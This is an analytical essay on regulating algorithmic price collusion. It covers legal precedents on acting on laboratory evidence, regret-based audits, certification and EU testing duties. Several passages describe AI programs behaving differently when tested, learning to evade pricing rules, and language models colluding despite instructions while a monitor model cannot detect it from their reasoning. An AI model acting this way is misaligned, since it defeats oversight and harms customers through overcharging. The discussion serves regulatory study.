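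Foreseeability matters in many American product cases too. Under a widely used test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks, so a published experiment could help show that a risk was foreseeable, much as it could in a negligence claim. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. California has passed a narrower law, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants in California can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, although each new experiment makes that argument harder to defend.

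## Acting on laboratory evidence before harm is observed

Someone who sues for negligence or over a defective product has already suffered harm. A regulator who wants to prevent the first warehouse fire, or the first overcharge, must act sooner and on weaker evidence. Health and environmental regulators have done this for decades, sometimes with little more than tests on animals. US courts have had to decide when such evidence is enough.

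### Risk without proof of injury

From 1955, the Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed the waste into Lake Superior, eventually about 67,000 tons a day. Duluth and other towns got their drinking water from the lake. In 1973 the federal government, which was already suing over the pollution, argued that the waste contained fibres much like asbestos. Doctors knew that asbestos caused cancer in workers who inhaled a lot of it, but not whether it was dangerous to swallow, or to breathe at the lower levels found in Silver Bay.

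The evidence in the Eighth Circuit's *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) was mixed. One researcher fed asbestos to rats for up to six months and found no fibres in their gut tissue, but two others found that fibres had passed into the body. Tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years contained virtually no fibres from the plant. The judges concluded that nobody had yet shown harm to public health, and that they could not call future harm more likely than not. They still upheld an order against the company because the fibres raised a "reasonable medical concern".

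The appeal judges did soften the trial judge's order, which had required the plant to stop its discharges immediately and therefore to close. The plant accounted for 12 percent of US iron ore production, according to Resources' *Compromise on Taconite*. The appeal judges gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste disposal onto land, and required quicker action on the dust in the air, which worried them more. The "reasonable time" was about five years, since the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency* gives the federal deadline for ending the dumping as 15 April 1980.

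In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld, by five votes to four, an order requiring refiners to reduce lead in petrol in stages over five years. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the EPA had found a significant risk, particularly to city children. Manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. The court rejected both arguments. Judge Wright wrote that a hurricane can endanger a town and still leave it unharmed. Danger depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm, so a small chance of a grave harm can be enough. The EPA could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", but it could rely on preliminary data and theoretical projections.

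The wording of the statute was crucial. Another section of the same Act let the EPA list a pollutant for national air standards only if it had an "adverse effect" on health, and the judges read this as requiring actual harm. They thought the stricter test reasonable because a listing forces every state to plan how to control the pollutant. The CMA's power to order remedies after a market investigation is closer to this stricter test, because the CMA must first find harm to competition in a real market. A legislature that wanted regulators to act on simulations of pricing programs would need wording closer to "will endanger".

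Asbestos and lead had both injured people at higher doses, so the courts were deciding whether a known harm also occurred at lower ones. Nobody has confirmed that autonomous collusion has caused any customer to be overcharged, so the case for acting on it is weaker. But the EPA's way of combining evidence would still be useful. The agency used animal experiments, which control the dose but leave it uncertain whether the results apply to humans, together with population studies and clinical studies of volunteers. For pricing programs, simulations correspond to the animal experiments, and the German petrol data to the population studies. Controlled trials in real markets, the equivalent of the clinical studies, are mostly missing.

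### The significant-risk requirement

Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many solvents, had caused leukaemia in workers who breathed high concentrations of it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had little evidence of harm at the existing limit of 10 parts per million. But its policy was to presume that no level of a cancer-causing substance was safe, so it cut the limit to 1 part per million, the lowest it considered feasible. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that, by OSHA's figures, employers would have to invest about $266 million and spend at least another $187 million in the first year to reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers.

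The Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in the *Benzene* decision. Justice Stevens, whose opinion had the most support, wrote that OSHA must first find that the existing limit left workers facing a significant risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, he wrote, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be. He added that OSHA had to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not", though only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. Even this test would not require the harm itself to be likely, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could count as a significant risk.

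OSHA lost largely because it had not tried to estimate the risk. An industry witness had calculated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is a death risk of up to 1 in 2,000 per worker, not far below Stevens's example of a risk worth acting on. OSHA rejected this estimate and relied on its general policy instead.

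A regulator of pricing programs would face the same objection if it argued only that any learning program might collude. It would need at least a rough estimate of how many markets have conditions that allow collusion, how often programs would reach high prices in them, and how much customers would lose. But Stevens allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions where reputable scientists supported them. He also suggested that OSHA could require monitoring at exposures below its limit to check whether the limit was low enough.

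Regulators can therefore lawfully require monitoring on weaker evidence than they need to set a limit. A Justice Department brief describes a later dispute about dust in cottonseed mills. Similar dust had made textile workers ill, but the government found too little evidence of a significant risk in cottonseed mills to lower their exposure limits. Medical experts unanimously recommended regular health checks, both to protect susceptible workers and to find out how large the risk was. The government required the checks, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the requirement in 1987.

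### Bans based on animal tests

Congress sometimes sets the threshold itself. The Delaney Clause, adopted for food additives in 1958 and for colour additives in 1960, forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise an additive that causes cancer in humans or animals. DLA Piper's *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3 under the Delaney Clause* (2025) notes that the ban applies even if the probability of risk to people is low or zero. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit refused to let the FDA exempt a cosmetic dye that the agency thought would cause cancer in one user in 19 billion. That risk is much smaller than the one Stevens had dismissed as clearly insignificant.

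In January 2025 the FDA applied the clause to Red No. 3, a dye used in food and medicines. A 2022 petition had cited two studies in which male rats developed cancer after high doses. The dye raises the level of a thyroid hormone to which rats are unusually sensitive, and the FDA (2025) stated that the dye causes cancer in male rats in a way that does not occur in humans. The agency revoked the authorisation anyway, "as a matter of law". Daily Intake's *FDA Announces Red No. 3 Authorizations to Be Revoked* (2025) reports that tests found no cancer in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye and drug manufacturers until 18 January 2028, according to Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025).

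The evidence on saccharin was similar, but the legal result was the opposite. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the artificial sweetener after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in male rats fed a diet of 5 percent saccharin. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the US market, and the public objected to the ban. Congress blocked it and required a warning label instead. Researchers later found that large doses form a deposit in rats' urine that irritates the bladder, and that this deposit does not form in the same way in human urine. In 2000 the US National Toxicology Program took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress dropped the warning label.

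The main advantage of a rule like the Delaney Clause is that it is simple to apply, because nobody has to argue about the size of the risk. It does little damage when manufacturers have good substitutes, as they do for a red dye. But it excludes evidence about how the harm arises, which can show whether a laboratory result will hold outside the laboratory.

Some simulated collusion resembles the rats' tumours in this respect. In Conjeaud and colleagues' experiments, for example, one kind of collusion depended on programs changing their prices at the same moment. A law banning every program that had ever colluded in a simulation would treat that kind the same as collusion that persists under more realistic conditions.

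### The same evidence in a damages claim

Individual claimants usually need laboratory evidence that matches their own case more closely. Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia, sued several manufacturers after he developed lung cancer. At work he had often put his hands and arms into transformer fluid, some of which contained toxic chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. The trial judge excluded the experts' testimony, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997).

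The studies used infant mice, while Joiner was an adult who had been exposed to PCBs in far weaker concentrations and had a different kind of cancer. No study had found that PCBs caused cancer in adult mice. The Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. It did not rule out animal studies in general, but Joiner's lawyers had defended their use only in principle, without explaining why these studies applied to him. Another judge could still admit similar testimony, because the Court asked only whether this judge had abused her discretion.

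Stevens, who dissented in part, pointed out that the EPA also reaches conclusions by weighing many inconclusive studies together, though it uses a somewhat different threshold from a trial. The thresholds differ with good reason, because the EPA decides whether a substance endangers a population, whereas Joiner had to show that one had contributed to his own illness.

The owner of the burned warehouse would have the same difficulty. The published experiment might show that a fire was foreseeable, which matters for negligence, but it involved a similar system rather than the one in the warehouse. An expert could narrow this gap in a way no doctor could have for Joiner, by running a saved copy of the warehouse's software on the warehouse's temperature records to see whether it let the batteries overheat before the fire.

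### Exploitable and exploited software flaws

Computer security has separate legal categories for flaws that attackers could use and flaws they have used. Since 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has kept a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It adds a flaw only if reliable evidence shows that someone has used it, or tried to use it, in a real attack. A researcher's published demonstration is not enough. The directive that created the catalogue required federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws, normally within two weeks for new ones.

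The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets different duties for flaws that could be exploited and flaws that already are. Manufacturers must not put a product on the market with a known exploitable flaw, meaning one that an attacker could effectively use under practical operating conditions. If they learn that someone is actively exploiting a flaw, they must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The Act set the reporting duty to begin in September 2026 and most of the other duties to begin in December 2027.

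Most published software flaws have no recorded attacks. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) used records of attacks from July 2016 to the end of 2022 and found that attackers had used or tried to use 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4 percent. The true share may be higher, because some attacks go undetected.

This figure is a good reason not to assume that whatever is possible will happen, but it is a poor estimate of how likely pricing programs are to collude. An attacker has to choose among thousands of flaws, whereas a pricing program may arrive at collusion without anyone choosing it, and its owner profits when it does.

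The European division of duties would suit pricing software better than the American catalogue, which would require no action until someone had confirmed collusion in a real market. A supplier could have one duty not to sell a program that it knows will collude under realistic conditions, and another to report collusion in live use. As with software flaws, results that depend on an artificial test would not count as realistic.

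### A rule for deciding

These examples suggest a more practical form of the earlier inequality. Let p still be the chance that the behaviour carries over to ordinary use, but let H be the total harm if it does, s the share of that harm a rule would prevent, and C the rule's cost, which firms pay whether or not the behaviour occurs. The regulator should act if

p × H × s > C.

Suppose collusion by pricing programs would cost customers $400 million, and a rule costing $20 million would prevent half of that. The rule is worth adopting if p is above

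$20 million / ($400 million × 0.5) = 10%.

The table compares this rule with two invented alternatives. The last column assumes that p is 20 percent.

| Rule | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Act if p is above | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records of how programs set prices | $1 million | 10% | 2.5% | $7 million |
| Limit how programs may respond to rivals | $20 million | 50% | 10% | $20 million |
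| Ban learning programs | $100 million | 90% | 28% | −$28 million |

A rule can pass this test and still be worse than another option. If p were 40 percent, the ban would bring a net benefit of $44 million, but the limit would bring $60 million. The ban is the best of the three only if p is above 50 percent.

The experiments don't give a precise value of p, but the regulator only has to decide whether p is above the threshold. The other numbers are uncertain too, and the law may bar the regulator from using some of them. Under the Delaney Clause, they are irrelevant once an animal test is positive. In the *Benzene* decision, Justice Stevens left open whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits. Justice Powell would have required it to, and thought a standard unreasonable if its cost was wholly disproportionate to the expected benefit.

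### What better evidence is worth

Waiting for more evidence saves the cost of the rule if the behaviour turns out not to carry over. If it does carry over, customers suffer harm in the meantime that the rule would have prevented. Suppose that the $400 million of harm would be spread evenly over ten years, that the $20 million is a single payment, and that a study would settle the matter in one year. If p is 20 percent, acting now has an expected net benefit of $20 million. If the regulator waits, there is a 20 percent chance that it will adopt the rule a year late, prevent $180 million of harm instead of $200 million, and pay $20 million. That is worth

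0.2 × ($180 million − $20 million) = $32 million.

Waiting is better by $12 million, so the study is worth doing if it costs less than that.

| Chance that the behaviour carries over | Act now | Wait a year for a conclusive study |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$10 million | $8 million |
| 20% | $20 million | $32 million |
| 50% | $80 million | $80 million |
| 80% | $140 million | $128 million |

At 5 percent, a regulator would have good reason to spend up to $8 million on a study even though the rule is not justified. At 80 percent, the study would probably only confirm what the regulator already expects, and customers would lose more from waiting for the study than they would gain from its results.

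Delay also costs more when harm comes quickly. At 20 percent, each year of waiting costs $4 million, so the advantage of waiting disappears after four years. If all the harm would occur within two years, even one year's delay would be too long, because it would reduce the value of waiting to $16 million.

These figures assume a conclusive study, but most studies are inconclusive. If another simulation could only move the estimate from 20 percent to 15 or 25, the regulator would adopt the $20 million rule either way, and the simulation would be worth nothing for this decision. A trial in a real market, or saved copies of a program from before and after prices rose, would be much more likely to change the decision.

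The lower court in the benzene case applied similar reasoning. OSHA had also banned skin contact with liquid benzene, although old studies disagreed about whether skin absorbs it. The only expert who testified about absorption said a simple test could settle the question. The lower court held that OSHA had to obtain that information before making an industry change its working practices. The U.S. Supreme Court said this may have been correct but rejected the ban because OSHA had not found a significant risk.

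Waiting is hardest to justify when the harm would stay hidden. In the lead case, the feared effects might have appeared only after a lifetime of exposure, and researchers could not find an unexposed group for comparison because lead was everywhere. Overcharges can stay hidden too, particularly if most sellers in a market adopt pricing programs at about the same time. For such harms, a regulator can adopt the cheap record-keeping rule in the first table immediately and use the records to decide about the other rules.

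### Programs and owners that respond

A learning system is in some ways easier to test than a chemical. Toxicologists extrapolate from rats because they cannot give people dangerous doses. A regulator with access to a pricing program can test copies of the program itself and simulate years of price changes in a short time without hurting anyone. What remains uncertain is mainly the market, including what rivals do and how often costs change.

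Unlike a dye, a program may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test, but a learning system might come to treat tests differently without being programmed to. It may also adapt to the rule itself. If a law forbade programs to respond to a rival's price cut within an hour, programs trained under that law might learn to punish cuts after two hours, even if nobody at the firm had planned the evasion.

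Owners of learning systems can also respond to a ban, as chemical companies do, by switching to a substitute. Before prohibiting a fuel additive, the EPA had to find that any likely replacement would not endanger health as much or more. A regulator who banned one kind of learning program for setting prices would need to make the same check, since firms might switch to language models that keep prices just as high.

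Such responses reduce s, the share of harm that the rule prevents. If firms and programs found ways around the $20 million rule, so that it prevented 20 percent of the harm instead of 50, the threshold for p would rise from 10 to 25 percent. A regulator who estimated s from programs trained before the rule existed would probably set the threshold too low.

The evidence also goes out of date faster. Red No. 3 is the same molecule today as when it was tested on rats, but a supplier can update a pricing program overnight, and even an unchanged program may behave differently when a competitor installs a new one. A test result is good evidence only for the version tested, in markets like the one in the test, so the regulator would have to repeat the test when the program or the market changed substantially.

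## Auditing pricing programs for collusion

A regulator checking whether a pricing program colludes can have experts read its code or can test how it behaves. Harrington distinguished these two methods in his 2018 proposal to outlaw certain algorithms. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, see problems with both. Reading source code requires expensive experts and may expose a developer's trade secrets, and a neural network's code reveals little about how it will set prices. Tests with simulated inputs cover only a small share of the situations a program could meet. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1970, tests can reveal bugs but cannot prove there are none.

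Hartline and colleagues propose auditing a seller using its records of prices and sales. An auditor estimates what the seller would have earned at other prices, and checks whether the seller passed up profit that a competitive seller would have taken. Sellers who collude keep passing up the profit from undercutting each other. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller that holds its price at 1.78 gives up about 0.032 in profit a round, while a seller at the competitive benchmark gives up nothing.

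### Calibrated regret

Computer scientists call this forgone profit *regret*. Let pₜ be the seller's price in round t, c its cost per unit, and xₜ(p) the quantity it would have sold in that round at price p, with its rivals' prices unchanged. Let σ be a rule that replaces each price with another, such as "charge $1.60 whenever you charged $1.80". Calibrated regret is the largest average gain that any such rule would have brought over T rounds:

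R = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ)].

Hartline and colleagues treat a seller as competitive if its calibrated regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit only with what it would have earned by charging one price throughout.

Suppose a petrol station has equal numbers of busy and quiet days. It charges $1.80 per unit on busy days and $1.40 on quiet ones, and each unit costs it $1.00. The table gives invented sales figures for three prices.

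| Day | Price | Units sold | Profit at a cost of $1.00 | Profit at a cost of $1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | $1.40 | 1,100 | $440 | $220 |
| Busy | $1.60 | 900 | $540 | $360 |
| Busy | $1.80 (charged) | 600 | $480 | $360 |
| Quiet | $1.40 (charged) | 800 | $320 | $160 |
| Quiet | $1.60 | 200 | $120 | $80 |
| Quiet | $1.80 | 50 | $40 | $30 |

The station earns $400 a day on average. The best single price, $1.40, would have earned $380 a day, so the station has no best-in-hindsight regret. But replacing $1.80 with $1.60 would have earned it another $60 on each busy day. Averaged over all days, that gain gives a calibrated regret of $30 a day.

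An audit that measures calibrated regret detects a seller that competes for some customers and colludes over the rest. Sellers can still raise their prices at the same time and pass the audit. Hotels in a business district, for example, can all charge more on weekdays, as long as each charges its most profitable price given what the others charge.

### From records to a verdict

A real auditor would not have this table, because the station charges only one price at a time. The program therefore has to vary its prices at random and record the probability of each price, the price it drew and the quantity the station sold. Suppose the program had a 10 percent chance of drawing $1.60 on a busy day, drew it, and the station sold 900 units. The auditor enters 900 ÷ 0.1 = 9,000 for that day, and zero for busy days when the program drew another price. Over many busy days, the entries average about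 900.

From these estimates, the auditor finds the best replacement for each price and adds up the gains to get the seller's regret. Since the auditor may not know the seller's cost, they repeat the calculation for every cost in a plausible range and keep the lowest regret. They then add a margin for statistical error, which is larger if the program rarely tries some prices. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target, r.

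Hartline and colleagues prove that the audit is reliable if the number of rounds is at least

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)².

Here k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest of them, m is the lowest probability the program gives any price, and α is the accepted chance of error. Sales are measured as a share of potential customers. If the station has 1,100 potential customers a day, its regret of $30 is about 2.7 cents per customer. With α at 5 percent and m at 10 percent, detecting that regret would take about 220 million rounds, or about 25,000 years at one price change an hour. An online shop that drew a new price for each of 100,000 daily visitors would need about six years.

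Random prices also cost the seller money. A competitive station would charge $1.60 on busy days and $1.40 on quiet ones, earning $430 a day on average. If it had to charge each of the other two prices a tenth of the time, it would earn $32 a day less, or about 7 percent.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement that a program must sometimes charge every price. If the program never charges a price, the auditor assumes that it would have sold as much as at the next lower price it does use. This gives the highest regret consistent with the records, which they call pessimistic regret. The assumption barely affects a shop that charges $2.99 and never $3.00, because the auditor can credit $3.00 with at most one extra cent a unit. But a competitive station that never tried $1.80 on busy days would probably fail, because the auditor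 would assume that it could have sold 900 units at that price and earned $720 instead of $540.

If the program changes its behaviour slowly, the refined audit can also work without recorded probabilities, because the auditor can estimate them from the prices charged over a period. The audit still needs a lot of data, and Hartline and colleagues think it is best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

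### What a pass or a failure means

The last column of the table shows how a colluding seller could pass. If the auditor considers a cost of $1.20 plausible, the station's regret disappears, because $1.60 and $1.80 are then equally profitable on busy days. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation where two Q-learning programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would pass if the auditor considered the higher cost plausible. To prevent this, a regulator would have to investigate firms' actual costs or require software suppliers to log the costs their customers enter.

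A seller can also fail the audit without colluding. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive price, but a single badly trained program can cause such a price. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, points out that a seller who deliberately leads others to a high price looks the same as one who charges it out of ignorance. The slow seller in the earlier example, which faced a rival with instant pricing software, would also fail, because the audit holds the rival's price fixed even though the rival would respond to any cut at once. A failed audit is therefore a better reason to make a firm change its program than to fine it for collusion.

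### High prices without threats

Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by threatening to punish price cuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high without such threats. In the paper's simplest market, two sellers compete and the cheaper one takes every customer. One seller uses a learning program whose average profit approaches what the best fixed price would have earned in hindsight. The other may use any pricing policy that earns it at least as much as random prices would. Both then earn a substantial share of the monopoly profit.

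Suppose that supplying the product costs nothing and every customer will pay up to $1. One seller picks a random price between zero and $1 each round, and the other uses a learning program. If the program charges p, it undercuts the random seller with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. These earnings are highest at 50 cents, so the program learns to charge 50 cents and earns an average of 25 cents a round. The random seller earns an average of 12.5 cents, all from rounds when its price is below 50 cents. Customers pay 37.5 cents on average, although competition would have pushed the price close to zero. With better-chosen random prices, the average price could reach about 74 cents, according to the paper's numerical results.

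A ban on punishing price cuts would not help these customers, because the random seller ignores its rival. Hartline and colleagues reply that the regret audit would catch the random seller, which could have earned almost 50 cents a round by slightly undercutting the learning program. The learning program would pass, but they add that prices cannot stay above the competitive level if both sellers' calibrated regret approaches zero. A regulator therefore has to audit all the important sellers, since one seller's pass does not show that the market is competitive. Even then, the weaker measure would not be enough, because they construct a market in which both sellers have almost no best-in-hindsight regret but still charge high prices in a substantial share of rounds.

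### What learning programs can reach

Programs can also reach high prices by estimating demand badly. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* studies sellers that estimate demand from their own prices and sales and ignore their competitors' prices. In three simulated runs with identical settings, prices ended near the competitive level of 1.56 in one run and near the collusive level of 2.08 in another, while the third had no clear outcome. A regulator who tested such a program only once could pass or fail it by chance.

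This problem may partly correct itself. Sellers that take account of competitors' prices earn more than those that don't, and their presence brings prices to the competitive level. If every seller ignores its competitors' prices, prices still become competitive as long as all sellers keep experimenting, but the experiments permanently reduce their revenue.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that regulators cannot always prevent collusion by stopping programs from learning anything useful from each other's behaviour. In some games, this is impossible for a broad class of programs, including ones that would pass the audit. Such a program can earn more than any fixed action would have, because its changes of action come to track its opponent's. Hartline and colleagues conclude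 that a ban on all implicit exchange of information would also exclude programs that compete well. They prefer testing records from actual use and giving legal protection to programs that pass.

The same proof shows that these programs do not always reach a Nash equilibrium, so the static Nash price may be the wrong benchmark in some markets. But the proof relies on specially constructed games, and other researchers have shown that some learning programs do reach the equilibrium in standard pricing games.

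### Certification before use

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues argue that regulators should presume that language models which reason in writing will collude. Before using such a model to make market decisions, a firm would have to test it in representative situations and show that it does not undermine competition. Their main argument is that no other evidence is reliable. A model may collude even if the firm's instructions forbid it. When the researchers steered models towards extreme collusion or strong competition, another language model could not tell from the written reasoning which way they had been steered.

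Critics may object that collusion in simple simulated markets proves little about real ones. Riemer and colleagues reply that the same objection would apply to any simulation, and that real markets have stable competitors and predictable seasons, which make coordination easier. This reply is not very convincing, because real markets also have changing costs and dissimilar sellers, which make coordination harder.

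A second objection is that programs should be as free as people to collude tacitly. Riemer and colleagues reply, much as Sethi does, that the law tolerates tacit collusion only for practical reasons. One is that people find such collusion difficult, and the review that Calvano and colleagues quote supports this for groups of three or more.

Others would rely on existing competition law and evidence of high prices. Riemer and colleagues respond that high prices and stable market shares have many innocent causes, so a court could not attribute them to collusion without knowing how the program behaves. This is their best argument, because a behavioural test could supply evidence that the price record lacks.

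They also doubt that technical safeguards, competition among AI suppliers or later monitoring would be enough. In their experiments, small, openly available models colluded despite making partly random decisions, and firms have little reason to reject a program that raises their profits. But they go too far in suggesting that monitoring would leave regulators without usable evidence. The regret audit requires a lot of data, but not proof of intent or prior knowledge of demand.

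### Choosing the opponents

A certifier's choice of the other sellers in a test can decide the result. The learning program in the 50-cent example charges a high price against the random seller. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that, in the same market, prices fall to the competitive level if the program uses one of several common learning methods and faces a copy of itself. A certifier who looked only at prices could pass the program in one test and fail it in the other. Prices also varied with the pairing in the earlier experiments with mixed pairs of programs.

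Testing against a varied panel of opponents would help, but a firm's real rivals may use programs that are not on the panel or change programs after the test. The certifier should measure each program's regret as well as the market price. The learning program does the best it can against the random seller, and failing the program would make its owner responsible for the rival's behaviour.

### Remedies tested in simulation

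*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* compares three remedies in the market that Fish and colleagues used, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as both sellers. Without a remedy, instructions that stressed profitability led to prices above the competitive benchmark in 76 percent of runs, but above the monopoly price in only about 5 percent. Adding a warning to the instructions lowered prices but left them above the benchmark. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to the benchmark. Adding a third seller that set random prices had the largest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level calculated for a market with such a seller.

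The third seller's effect differs from that in the 50-cent example, where random prices kept the market price high, because this random seller joined two existing competitors instead of replacing one. A regulator could seldom add a seller to a real market, so the damages are the more practical remedy. They grew with the overcharge, an idea from an earlier model by Harrington in which such damages lowered a cartel's long-run price but fixed fines did not change it. In a simulation, the researcher knows the competitive price needed to measure the overcharge, but a court would have to estimate it. The court would also need a law that made firms liable for collusion without an agreement.

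Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, change the training instead. They compare how often a program chooses each price after its rival has cut its price with how often it does so otherwise. During training, they subtract from its reward

λ × ½ Σ |f(p) − g(p)|,

where f(p) and g(p) are the probabilities of price p in the two situations, the sum runs over all prices, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A program that always charges 1.78 normally and always 1.54 after a cut incurs the full penalty, λ. One that ignores cuts incurs none. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, under their assumptions, a large enough penalty rules out any stable outcome in which threats keep prices high. In their experiments, it substantially reduced collusion by Q-learning programs, and it also worked with a version that uses neural networks.

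The penalty would not prevent high prices that arise without threats. It could also discourage honest competition, since a competitive seller often has good reason to lower its price after a rival does. And a firm that profits from collusion would not add the penalty to its own program unless the law required it.

### Who would pay

Sellers would bear most of the cost of a regret audit, through record-keeping and the profit they lose on random prices. Software suppliers could reduce the cost of record-keeping by building the records into their products. Customers would sometimes see prices change only because of the audit, and the regulator would have to pay to investigate firms' costs.

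Under certification, the firm using the model would have to produce the evidence. Running the tests need not be expensive, since the full set of experiments in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* cost about $100. Designing realistic markets and repeating the tests after each update would probably cost much more. A small shop might rely on its supplier's certificate, but that would be weak evidence if the shop connected the model to its market differently from the certified setup.

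Both schemes remain proposals in the 2026 papers by Hartline and colleagues and Riemer and colleagues, who write that a comprehensive certification still has to be developed. Klobuchar's bill would give US antitrust agencies the power to audit pricing algorithms, but Congress has not passed it.

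## Required adversarial testing

EU law already requires some financial firms and AI developers to test their systems. A required test can reveal harmful behaviour before it hurts anyone, and a firm like the cooling company can no longer avoid awkward evidence by not looking for it. But a company could still choose a test that it expects to pass, so the duty's effect depends heavily on how the law defines it.

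### The parts of a testing duty

If a legislature told the cooling company only to "test the system for safety", the company's own engineers could run the software for an afternoon, watch the temperatures it reports, and file the result away. In the published experiment, a similar system let batteries overheat between temperature readings, so a test that relied on the same readings would miss the problem.

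A better rule would specify who does the testing, which behaviours they look for, and how hard they must try to find them. It might require an outside tester to look for overheating at any moment, using separate thermometers. A tester with a copy of the software could search for the combinations of weather and electricity prices most likely to cause overheating, rather than wait for them to occur.

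The rule also has to specify who sees the test results and what happens if a product fails. If only the company sees the results and it can still sell a product that failed, warehouse owners have to rely on the company's conscience or its fear of being sued.

Legislators would face the same choices with pricing programs. A certifier of the kind Riemer and colleagues propose would test a program in representative situations. An adversarial tester would also search for the rivals, demand patterns and instructions most likely to make the program collude.

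### Three duties in European law

Firms that trade by algorithm in the EU have had to test their software since January 2018, when the financial markets law known as MiFID II took effect. Article 17 of the law says that their systems must be "fully tested and properly monitored". *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to have a method of testing before it deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm. The method must ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must run these tests separately from live trading. Someone chosen by senior management must then authorise the release, and the firm must set limits in advance on the size and number of the algorithm's orders.

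The words "unintended manner" suit learning systems. Nobody at the firm intended the futures program to teach itself to spoof, so the firm's tests should have caught the spoofing. But the firm designs those tests, and if they used only historical prices, which do not respond to orders, the program could pass and still learn to manipulate prices once it was trading live.

A program that keeps learning may also change so much that its earlier test no longer applies. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, advises firms to consider testing again after they retrain a machine-learning component. It warns that several small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The briefing is not binding, and it acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor the detailed rules specifically address AI.

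The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires a much tougher test, though for a different danger, the hacking of large financial firms. Article 26, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires firms selected by regulators to undergo a threat-led penetration test (TLPT) at least every three years. Specialists study how real attackers operate and then use the same methods to try to break into the firm's live systems.

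*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how the tests must be run. The testers must use at least three scenarios and spend at least 12 weeks on the attack. The firm's security staff must not know about the test, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. If the testers get stuck, the few insiders who manage the test can help them past the obstacle so they can test the defences behind it.

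One of the scenarios may go beyond known threats to a "forward-looking and potentially fictive" one. A bank could therefore include an attack that researchers have demonstrated in the laboratory but no criminal has tried. This allowance is small, because a bank that chooses three scenarios must base at least two of them on known threats.

The EU's AI Act has required adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Article 55, *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to carry out and document this testing to find and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act's *Recital 114* adds that developers should evaluate a model particularly before its first release. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing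 operations, though the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes that threshold as under review.

Article 55 gives little detail on how to test. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, and a developer that does not follow the code must show that it complies with the article in some other adequate way. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the code, requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour as well as tests for known risks. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and must test it under conditions that match how customers are expected to use it. The developer must normally bring in independent evaluators too.

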